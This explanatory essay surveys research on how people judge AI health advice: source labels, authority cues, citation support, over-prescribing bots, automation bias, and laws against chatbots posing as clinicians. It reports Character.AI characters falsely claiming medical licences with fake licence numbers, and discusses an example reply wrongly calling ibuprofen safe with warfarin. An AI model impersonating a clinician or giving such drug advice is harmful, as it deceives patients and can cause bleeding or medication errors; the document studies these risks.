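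The doctors' answers may have fared worse because of their style. Participants found them harder to understand (3.97, against 4.58 and 4.48 for the two kinds of AI answer), and one of the published examples, about taping an athlete's fingers, is full of typing errors. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the doctors' answers averaged 47 words and the two kinds of AI answer averaged 44 and 40, which wasn't a significant difference. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* adds that doctors usually contribute to such forums voluntarily and may not have been trying to write their best answer. The comparison therefore applies more to quick forum replies than to consultations.

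A bigger problem is that some of the "low-accuracy" answers may have been better than the label suggests. One yes and three maybes add up to 9 points, so an answer could land in that group without any physician calling it inaccurate. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of the four scored the AI much lower, but others from the same institutions, who rated the material without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors. This doubt about the ratings weakens the claim that people trusted bad advice, but it doesn't affect the finding that they couldn't tell the AI's answers from a doctor's.

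GPT-3 is long out of date, but there is little reason to expect newer models to be easier to spot. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, found little evidence that people can recognise AI-written advice on diabetes or back pain. Neither living with the condition nor basic training helped, and participants relied on features of the text that were poor indicators of who wrote it. However, participants in an earlier study by Nov and colleagues, cited by Shulman's team, did better than chance, correctly identifying about 65% of chatbot and human replies.

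### What an AI label changes

People judge the same advice differently depending on who they think wrote it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people four short exchanges about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia. ChatGPT had drafted all the advice and a physician had edited it. Participants read that it came from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI.

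In the first of their two studies, the advice seemed more reliable with the physician's name on it than with the AI's, by 0.28 standard deviations. This is a small effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person who saw the physician label gives a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI label is

Φ(0.28 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With no effect at all, the chance would be 0.50. Empathy ratings fell by a similar amount, although the words were identical, so readers partly take warmth from the name on the advice. The label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand.

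Participants in the second study were also less willing to follow the advice when they were told AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. But when the researchers offered a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, 18.5% saved it after seeing the AI label and 19.3% after seeing the physician label. That difference could easily be chance, which suggests that a slightly lower opinion of AI advice doesn't stop people from wanting to try it.

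Adding a physician didn't remove the penalty, as advice from a physician working with AI was rated about the same as advice from AI alone. The penalty can also extend to the physician. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment with 1,276 adults, a physician's competence rating fell from 3.85 to 3.66 when the physician was described as using AI for diagnosis, and to 3.71 when described as using it only for administrative work.

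These experiments are compatible with Shekar's because they changed different things. Shekar's second experiment hid the author and compared different texts, while Reis's team kept the text the same and changed the named author. The way an answer is written can make it more credible even if the named author makes it less so.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied both the source of health information and its label. In a survey experiment, 142 people each read text from either human professionals or a language model, with a human or AI label that was not always true. They trusted the language model's text more than the professionals', and text with a human label more than text with an AI label. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both results. If the two effects simply add up, people trust AI text with a human label most. In Shekar's third experiment, which assigned labels at random,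 participants similarly found high-accuracy AI answers most trustworthy when they thought a doctor had written them, but the label made no difference for low-accuracy answers.

Professionals show the same pattern. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians did no better than chance at guessing who had written psychological advice, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written.

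A label can affect only readers who notice it, as Fogg's theory predicts. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults short nutrition texts written by ChatGPT. About half the participants got a note directly below the text saying that ChatGPT had written it. Of that group, 41.5% remembered any mention of a source, and 135 of the 383 (35%) identified the source as AI. Trust averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations that could be due to chance.

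Inattention could partly explain this. Reis's second study and Landrum's study both excluded people who couldn't recall the label. As a rough calculation, suppose a label lowers trust by 0.28 standard deviations in people who take it in and has no effect on anyone else. If 35% take it in, the average drop would be 0.35 × 0.28 ≈ 0.10, which is close to what König's team found. But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because even the readers who had noticed the note did not trust the text significantly less and were only less inclined to share it.

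The results also depend on what the AI label is compared with. König's team compared it with no label, whereas Reis's team compared it with a physician. Reis's study had no neutral version, so the gap it found could reflect lower ratings for AI, higher ratings for doctors, or both. Landrum's team also used a health professional for comparison, and advice from a human nurse scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, ahead of ChatGPT at 3.21 and the AI nurse at 3.13. Participants still rated both AI sources above the midpoint for competence and good intentions.

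People can also leave out the source when they pass advice on. König's team asked participants to write a WhatsApp message telling a friend what they had read, and 17 of the 569 messages (3%) mentioned AI. About half of the participants had seen no note about AI, so this low share overstates how often people drop a source they know about. Still, the friend would usually not know where the advice came from.

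People who choose to ask ChatGPT know that the answer comes from AI, so for them every answer is in effect labelled as AI. The penalty from that label is probably smaller for them than in the label experiments, which included people who would never ask an AI. Reis's participants rated AI advice higher if they already thought well of AI, and KFF found that users are far more trusting than non-users.

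Experience may further reduce distrust of AI advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred the AI's advice on 27% of moral dilemmas at first, and on 47% once they had seen how good it was. With medicines, experience can mislead. Someone who takes ibuprofen with warfarin once and doesn't bleed may decide that the assistant was right to call the combination safe.

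### Search results compared with a conversation

In *Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 21 people, 15 of them aged 18 to 24, looked up three health questions with Google and three with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4 and couldn't search the web. They trusted ChatGPT's information more, at 4.05 out of 5 against 3.77 for Google, and the kind of question made no difference. Their intentions to use the two tools for health were almost the same (3.52 and 3.57). Sun's team did not check whether the answers were correct, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

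In interviews afterwards, participants gave reasons that match the cues in the ibuprofen reply. One found ChatGPT more reliable because it explained the disease before listing the symptoms. Technical terms made an answer more credible, though also harder to follow. Another participant liked being able to describe a sore foot in a rambling paragraph, which Google "would never understand". Interpreting a question correctly shows that an assistant can handle language, but the user may take it as a sign that the answer will be correct too.

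Phrases like "maybe" and "I'm not sure" lowered trust, but one participant also distrusted answers that sounded too certain, because medicine is rarely so simple. Experience had made some participants more cautious, including one who no longer fully trusted ChatGPT after looking up references it gave and finding them all wrong.

Searching with Google took more effort than asking ChatGPT, but it gave people control over what they read. Several participants valued this most when they knew little about the subject, because comparing sites made them feel surer of the answer. Those who already knew something were happier with ChatGPT's single reply, which they could judge for themselves. This is a sensible division, since people who know little about a subject gain the most from comparing sources and are most at risk from a single confident reply.

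People can also trust an answer without being willing to take a medicine it recommends. One participant would follow online advice to drink water and stay in bed, but not advice to take a pill. Rating scales for health information in general can't measure this difference.

### When lay judgement tracks accuracy

Bickmore's participants trusted Siri most despite its poor record, but in some tests people catch most of the bad answers.

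Denecke and Gabarron asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate. Trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale for inaccurate answers. Age, self-rated health literacy and earlier use of chatbots for medical advice made no significant difference. The researchers decided which answers were accurate without a clinician, and showed everyone the answers in the same order.

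This is far better than Shekar's participants managed. To see how much better, imagine an assistant that gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a user who throws out every answer that seems wrong. With the acceptance rates from Denecke and Gabarron's study, the share of wrong answers among those the user keeps is

(0.10 × 0.23) ÷ (0.10 × 0.23 + 0.90 × 0.75) ≈ 3%.

If we treat Shekar's low-accuracy answers as the wrong ones, 87% of them pass as valid, along with 95% of the good ones:

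(0.10 × 0.87) ÷ (0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9%.

In the first case the user's judgement removes about two-thirds of the risk, and in the second it removes almost none.

The most likely reason is that the errors were of different kinds. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the wrong answer that fooled the fewest people, 11%, said that heartburn is never dangerous and to ignore it. Many adults have heard otherwise, or would at least be wary of "never". The one that fooled the most, 36%, blamed a headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. That sounds plausible, and rejecting it takes some medical knowledge. The claim that ibuprofen and warfarin don't affect each other because they work in different ways is much more like the headache answer. None of the study's 15 answers tested an interaction between two drugs, so the 23% may be too optimistic for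 questions about interactions.

People tended to rate the chatbot as confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. More people believed the two tentatively worded wrong answers (27% and 36%) than any of the three firmly worded ones (11% to 22%). The answers were about different complaints, so this doesn't prove that hedging makes an error more convincing, but it does show that tentative wording is not enough to make people reject a wrong answer.

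Prior knowledge is the only one of the six cues that can catch a wrong drug fact, and it works only when that knowledge is correct. In Landrum's experiment, people were less willing to recommend accurate advice if it contradicted their expectations. The difference was 0.28 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.15 between the nurse and the AI sources. Expectations lead people to reject "heartburn is never dangerous," but they could also make someone who has taken ibuprofen for years doubt a correct warning about warfarin.

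## Authority: titles, institutions and citations

People who can't test a claim about a drug can still look for authority cues, which are signs of the adviser's expertise or official standing, such as a title, an institution's name or a citation. These cues are usually informative when the adviser is human. A doctor studies for years to get a licence and a medical board can take it away, so few untrained people can display one for long. A chatbot can call itself a "licensed psychiatrist" without meeting any of these requirements.

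A cue is useful only if it accompanies correct answers more often than wrong ones. In terms of odds,

odds of a correct answer, given the cue = odds without it × (share of correct answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with it).

Suppose an assistant is right nine times out of ten, so the odds that an answer is correct are 9 to 1. If it attaches a link to every answer, a link doesn't change those odds. If it attached links to 90% of its correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones, a correct answer would be twice as likely to have a link as a wrong one. A link would then raise the odds to 18 to 1, or about a 95% chance that the answer is correct.

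### An official voice in rural India

In one small experiment, putting a health department's name on a chatbot made people much better at rejecting its wrong advice. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain ran the experiment in August 2024 with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan (*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, 2026). These women, called ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), support mothers and newborns in their own communities. They had done the job for an average of 15 years, and none had used a chatbot built on a language model.

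The team mocked up WhatsApp exchanges with four bots that gave the same information in different voices. One question was when to give the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis. The neutral bot gave only the schedule. Another cited the share of local ASHAs who followed it, and a "friend" bot attributed it to Radhika, a fellow ASHA. The fourth displayed the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines. Each worker saw four answers, two to routine questions and two about awkward situations, such as a family that resists a hospital birth, and told the researcher which she would follow. About half the answers were deliberately wrong.

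On the routine questions, the workers followed 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones. Wadhwa's team measures calibrated trust as the difference between these rates, here 26 percentage points. A worker who followed every correct answer and no wrong ones would score 100, and one who followed every answer would score 0.

| Voice of the bot | Routine: correct answers followed | Routine: wrong answers followed | Awkward: correct answers followed | Awkward: wrong answers followed |
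|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
| What local ASHAs do | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Health department | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

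The groups were small, judging by counts calculated from the published percentages. The 9.1% is one answer out of 11, with a standard 95% confidence interval of under 1% to about 41%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because across both kinds of question workers followed 2 of 25 wrong answers given in the department's voice and 34 of 36 given in the friend's.

The workers' accounts help explain the difference. They said they agreed quickly with the friendly voice because it felt like a colleague nodding along, whereas the formal voice made them pause. One worker recalled that "when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared."

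An experienced ASHA had a good chance of recognising a false account of the department's guidelines from her training, because the researchers took their questions from the government's training course. A false story about a colleague is harder to dismiss, because some ASHA nearby may well have stopped counselling a reluctant family. A patient on warfarin has no such training, and an official voice could just as easily make a wrong answer about ibuprofen more convincing. The experiment didn't include patients, and it used only single screenshots. Wadhwa's team acknowledge that the formal voice might stop making people pause once they get used to it.

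The health department's voice was the safest but also the least popular. When the workers chose between pairs of bots, it won 11 of its 61 comparisons and the friend's voice won 53. A company that chose a style by user preference would therefore have picked the one whose mistakes people nearly always followed. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest a friendly voice for general learning and an official one that cites the guideline first once the conversation turns to doses or referrals.

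### A prescription as proof of care

A treatment can itself work as an authority cue. For *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) recruited people in July 2024 on a large Bangalore campus whose staff ranged from researchers to drivers and kitchen workers. They showed 100 of them pairs of chat transcripts about an adult's cold, a toddler's viral diarrhoea and a young woman's tension headaches. In each pair, both bots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis.

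One bot then followed clinical guidelines, recommending, for example, rest and fluids for the cold, with paracetamol if the fever rose. The other recommended what patients in India often receive: antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the 18-month-old toddler and a paracetamol injection for the headache. Antidiarrhoeals are unsuitable for children under two, so a parent who followed that advice would be making a medication error.

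Of the 100 participants, 54 chose the over-prescribing bot for at least two of the three illnesses, which is not significantly different from an even split. The share was 72% among those who had left education by grade 12, but 36% among those with a degree.

Many participants saw a prescription as care and advice to rest as inaction. One said, "We can take rest by ourselves," and asked why anyone would leave work to see a doctor for that. Another thought a bot that began by ruling out medicines "seems like a scam". Only two people said they preferred the guideline bot because antibiotics don't work on viruses. Participants also described the over-prescribing bot as smarter and more empathetic, although the conversations were equivalent until the bots recommended treatment. One said it sounded more like a doctor because it gave "a big medicine name", so naming a drug seems to have made the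 bot appear more authoritative.

For a second group of 100, the researchers added a short explanation to the guideline bot's advice. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. This time 85% preferred the guideline bot. The explanation may have been unusually effective because participants read the two transcripts side by side and it was a direct reason to reject the other bot's treatment. At home, a user normally sees one reply. The participants were also choosing for invented patients, and one said that it is hard to weigh facts "when the body is in pain".

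Some people still preferred the short, firm prescription. One saw no need for the extra information because a technology "will not say wrong things", which is almost exactly how the machine heuristic is defined.

### Whether a citation supports the claim

A citation lends an answer the authority of a journal or health service. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The NHS link in the invented ibuprofen reply points to a source that exists but doesn't support the claim. A page about ibuprofen for healthy adults might support every sentence of an answer and still be inadequate for someone on warfarin.

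Earlier models were known to invent references. *Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education* found that 383 of 3,250 references, or about 12%, were invented. Tools that search before they answer can avoid this, and OpenEvidence appears to do so.

A harder test of a citation is whether the source supports the statement. SourceCheckup, an automated method that Stanford researchers published in Nature Communications in 2025, checks the medical statements in an answer against the sources cited for them. In an article on an earlier version of the work, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI reported that about 30% of statements from GPT-4 with web retrieval were not supported by their sources, and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

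Those two figures imply that unsupported statements are concentrated in some answers. If they fell at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but more than half of the answers were. If all answers were the same length, about 60% of the statements in the faulty half would lack support (0.30 ÷ 0.50). Opening two of the links in a faulty answer would then usually expose a problem, provided the reader could recognise it, which can take specialist knowledge. One of Stanford HAI's examples involves a failure to distinguish older defibrillators from newer biphasic ones, which use lower currents. According to the article, errors are also more likely for the lay questions that the public asks.

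GPT-4 did much better on scars. Raters judged that 95.8% of its real references supported the content, so about 84% of all its references both existed and gave support. The narrow subject may have helped, and so may the way raters defined support. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* counts a source as only partial support if it backs the broader topic but not the exact statement, whereas a more lenient rater could count the same source as full support. The scar and SourceCheckup figures describe GPT-4-era systems, so neither gives a rate for assistants in late 2026. More recently, Wilson's team found inaccurate summaries of cited sources in OpenEvidence, which suggests that unsupported claims remain a problem even when the references are real.

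AI assistants also cite poor sources on some subjects. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 540 answers from Microsoft's Copilot about dietary supplements. The researchers classed 72.7% of its 3,081 cited links as unverified sources, mostly blogs and other unregulated health sites. Their "verified" category was generous, since it included the websites of food and drug manufacturers, which have products to sell.

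Even doctors can be more reassured by a reference than they should be. Physicians interviewed in the US and the Netherlands for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking an assistant's references gave them a sense of security. One used the search assistant Perplexity because it lists its sources. The physicians described looking at how reliable a source was and what methods it used, but neither check shows whether the source supports the assistant's specific claim.

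### Models defer to authority too

Language models can be more likely to accept false medical claims when they appear in an authoritative source. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study in The Lancet Digital Health that tested 20 models on such claims. The researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of several real hospital discharge notes, collected health myths from Reddit, and had physicians write 300 short clinical scenarios. The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, almost 47% of those in discharge notes, and 9% of those from Reddit.

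Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models treated this as ordinary guidance.

The gap between 47% and 9% doesn't isolate the effect of the hospital format, because the false claims were different too. Doctors invented the recommendations in the notes, while the Reddit myths were already circulating, and the models may have learned from web pages that debunk them. A better test keeps the claim the same and changes the question. Claiming to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation was unusually effective at getting models to agree, but appealing to the claim's popularity reduced acceptance to about one in eight.

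Some deference to a hospital note is reasonable, because most notes are right and a doctor may have good reasons for an unusual combination of drugs. But assistants such as ChatGPT Health now read users' records, and one could repeat a mistyped dose from a discharge letter as its own advice. The patient would then have the same wrong dose from two apparent authorities. A safer assistant would point out that the dose is unusual and tell the patient to confirm it with the pharmacist.

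University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that models tuned for medicine were consistently more susceptible to misinformation than general ones, and that GPT-4o was the least susceptible of all. GPT-4o is now out of date, so the paper's percentages don't describe current assistants.

Results from more recent models also cast doubt on whether a "medical" label guarantees better answers. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises a 2026 comparison in Nature Medicine in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on exam questions, HealthBench and 100 real clinical queries. Twelve clinicians judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. In the NOHARM benchmark, however, clinical tools had the lowest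 rates of severe error. Both results can be right, since a tool may avoid dangerous omissions and still write less helpful answers, but a buyer can't tell from the label which strengths a product has.

False authority can also come from the material that models learn from or search. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review). According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that all of it was made up.

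By April 2024 Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the condition, but others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India were also fooled and cited the preprints in a paper in the journal Cureus, which later retracted it.

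Osmanovic Thunström was surprised by how much the preprints seemed to influence the models. Her team also planted blog posts at the same time, though, so the experiment can't show that the academic format was responsible. The models were also easier to mislead because no genuine source about bixonimania existed to contradict the fakes, whereas thousands of correct pages would contradict a false paper about warfarin and ibuprofen.

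### Rules against posing as a clinician

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), signed on 11 October 2025, specifically targets AI that passes for a health professional. The state already barred unlicensed people from using titles and letters that imply a health care licence. The new law makes those bans enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or in how it works. It also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing the AI's advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the licensing board for the profession concerned can seek a court order to stop it.

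The law regulates claims to a licence, not the quality of advice, so an assistant that openly describes itself as AI does not break it by recommending ibuprofen to someone on warfarin. The text also does not settle how boards should treat a doctor-like manner, which impressed several of Raghunath's participants even without a title.

The new law may also add less than it seems to. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) reports that board staff believed existing law already prohibited the same conduct where it concerned the practice of medicine. The new law still makes developers' responsibility explicit, and the board planned to create a code for tracking complaints.

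Pennsylvania relied on an older law when it sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026. The company's Character.AI service lets people talk to customisable characters. The Next Web's *A chatbot told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist* describes how an investigator told a character called Emilie that he felt depressed. Emilie claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and to hold licences in Pennsylvania and the UK, and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. Asked whether it could assess him for antidepressants, the chatbot replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor," according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

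The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks the court to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, the government does not have to show that anyone was injured, so the case is easier to bring than a lawsuit in which a family must link a death to a chatbot's advice. The harder task may be to establish that a role-playing character practises medicine in the legal sense.

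Such claims continued after the suit. In June, White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* that five role-playing bots had claimed to be doctors and given fake Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. A licence number is one of the few authority cues that users can check, because state boards keep public registers, but users have to think to look.

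Other states have banned a type of service, the AI therapy chatbot. According to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), seven had done so by 10 November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans are aimed at therapy, and most questions about painkillers or children's syrups fall outside it.

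## Why people act on advice without checking it

Someone who reads, wrongly, that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin can call a pharmacist before taking a tablet. Many people don't, even if they aren't sure the answer is right. In the Gallup survey, about a third of people who had recently used AI for health said they trusted its accuracy, 34% distrusted it, and 33% did neither, according to PBS. Whether someone checks depends on how likely an error seems, how bad it would be, and how much trouble checking takes.

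### When a check seems worth the trouble

A simple rule captures the decision. A person checks an answer when

perceived chance of error × perceived loss > cost of checking.

Comparing the expected loss from a wrong answer with the effort of checking it helps explain why sensible people skip a check they need, although people don't do the calculation explicitly. Suppose someone on warfarin asks an AI assistant what to take for a headache, and doesn't know that some painkillers raise their risk of bleeding. They think there is a 2% chance that the answer is wrong, and that the worst result would be a headache that lasts all afternoon, which they would pay $20 to avoid. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20 = $0.40, and they would pay more than that to avoid ten minutes on hold to a pharmacy, so they don't call. If they knew that a wrong answer could cause a serious bleed, and put that loss at $50,000,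 the same 2% chance would give an expected loss of $1,000, and they would call. They trust the assistant equally in both cases, but in the first they don't know about the bleeding because the answer left it out.

The rule also implies that people will check a better assistant less. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. They assume that people check right and wrong answers equally often and that a check always catches an error, so

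unchecked errors = questions × error rate × (1 − share checked).

| Questions | Error rate | Share checked | Wrong answers | Unchecked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 70% | 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 20 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 20% | 40 | 32 |

The error rate falls by a factor of five, but unchecked errors fall only from 30 to 16 per 1,000 questions. If use then doubles, there are 32 unchecked errors across 2,000 questions, slightly more than the original total. If people had kept checking 70% of answers, the better assistant would have left 6 unchecked errors per 1,000 questions.

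Less checking alone can't cause the whole rise. Even if nobody checked the better assistant's answers, it would make only 20 errors per 1,000 questions, so the total passes 30 only because people ask more questions. Each question is also safer, because the chance of an unchecked error falls from 3% to 1.6%, and some of the extra questions may replace a guess or a worse website.

Checking less is reasonable if errors really are rarer. But people may learn from easy questions that an assistant is reliable, then rely on it for hard ones. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time overall could be wrong much more often about drug interactions.

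### Knowledge, time and money

Few people know enough pharmacology to test a claim about a drug, but those who regularly ask AI about health are often confident in their own judgement. In its May poll, KFF found that 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. Frequent users may therefore see less need to check the advice they get.

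Even a little extra effort can deter people from correcting an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Checking an assistant's advice with a doctor takes effort that many people used the assistant to avoid. About four in five people who use chatbots for health want information quickly, and about two-thirds want it at little or no cost, based on the figures Kikuchi and colleagues give for all adults. In KFF's March poll, as reported by TechTarget, 19% of users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for turning to AI, and 27% said it was a minor one. The lack of a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason for 18% and a minor reason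 for 26%. People who can't afford a visit face the same expense if they are told to ask their doctor.

The price of an appointment can't fully explain why people don't check advice, because a pharmacist will usually answer a question for free and most medicines come with a leaflet. But the pharmacy may be closed when they need help. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that about four in ten of the recent users Gallup surveyed wanted help outside normal business hours.

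KFF found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Of all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without following up, so about 58% of the young users (21 ÷ 36) did not follow up with a provider.

Whether someone sees a doctor after getting advice is an imprecise measure of whether they checked it before acting. They may see a doctor a week after taking the tablet, while someone who asked whether to take paracetamol with food has little reason to see one at all. People also left online health information unchecked before chatbots. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) cites a 2013 Pew survey in which 35% of Americans who had used the internet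 to diagnose a condition did not confirm it with a clinician.

### What chatbot users say they do

Yun and Bickmore surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024 about where they had looked for health information online in the past year, and whether they had cross-checked or followed the information from each source. For chatbots, 48.4% had followed the information and 19.4% had cross-checked it. They did not report how many people followed it without cross-checking, but the share must be between 29% (if everyone who cross-checked it also followed it) and 48.4% (if no one who cross-checked it followed it).

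| Source | Users | Cross-checked | Followed | Followed without cross-checking (calculated limits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% | 14–51% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% | 34–65% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% | 14–50% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% | 36–58% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% | 29–48% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11.3% | 58.5% | 47–58% |
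| Voice assistants | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% | 29–42% |

People cross-checked chatbots less often than search engines, health websites, social media or forums. They also followed chatbots less often than any other source except voice assistants, which suggests that checking less wasn't a sign of blind trust. Some probably doubted the answer and ignored it without checking it. The survey therefore doesn't show that people act on unchecked advice more often when it comes from chatbots, and they could easily do so more often with health websites. Lower trust doesn't seem to explain why people followed chatbots less often, since the median trustworthiness rating was 4 out of 5 for every source.

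The 19.4% is imprecise because there were only 63 chatbot users, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 31%. The participants were paid survey-takers who were comfortable with technology, and only 17 of the 63 had asked a chatbot about medicines.

When people described how they had checked information from search engines, 40 of the 132 methods involved a health professional. None of the 16 methods for checking chatbots did, and most people used a Google search or a health website instead. Google now puts AI-written summaries above many of its results, so someone who checks a chatbot's answer with a Google search may only be comparing one language model's output with another's.

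### Automation bias

People can also stop checking because a system has usually been right. Psychologists who studied pilots and their instruments named this tendency automation bias. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes from Mosier and colleagues, is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. (Here the omission is the user's, whereas elsewhere the word refers to something missing from an answer.)

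In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested whether prescribers miss dangers that software fails to flag and follow its false warnings. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe listed medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The software gave correct alerts in a third of the scenarios and no alerts in another third. In the rest, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

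| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors, so the students had good reason to use them. But they made more errors with wrong alerts than with no alerts. The researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally incorrect and told them always to double-check against a drug reference built into the program, so checking took little effort, and the students knew enough to do it. But they had less at stake than a doctor, because no real patient would take the medicines. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people looked up everything they needed and still followed the wrong advice, so a check doesn't always catch an error, as the illustrative figures assume.

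People may be less likely to check an AI's advice after it has given a run of correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All the readers saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that run from a general willingness to follow the system. But *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that, in wider research, people are least likely to catch errors in a system that has generally been reliable.

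Automation bias can lead to medication errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs, including blood thinners, in 10% of cases.

Nearly all of this research is on professionals, and patients may do worse. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than experts do, and people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. (Lyell and colleagues found no such effect when they made their scenarios more complex.) But patients may also be more careful, because they are asking about one tablet they will swallow themselves, while a doctor may click through dozens of alerts in a shift. Patients also have less accuracy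 to lose, because someone who would otherwise have guessed can't fall from 80% correct to 20%. Patients therefore probably show the same tendency, though not at the rates measured in professionals.

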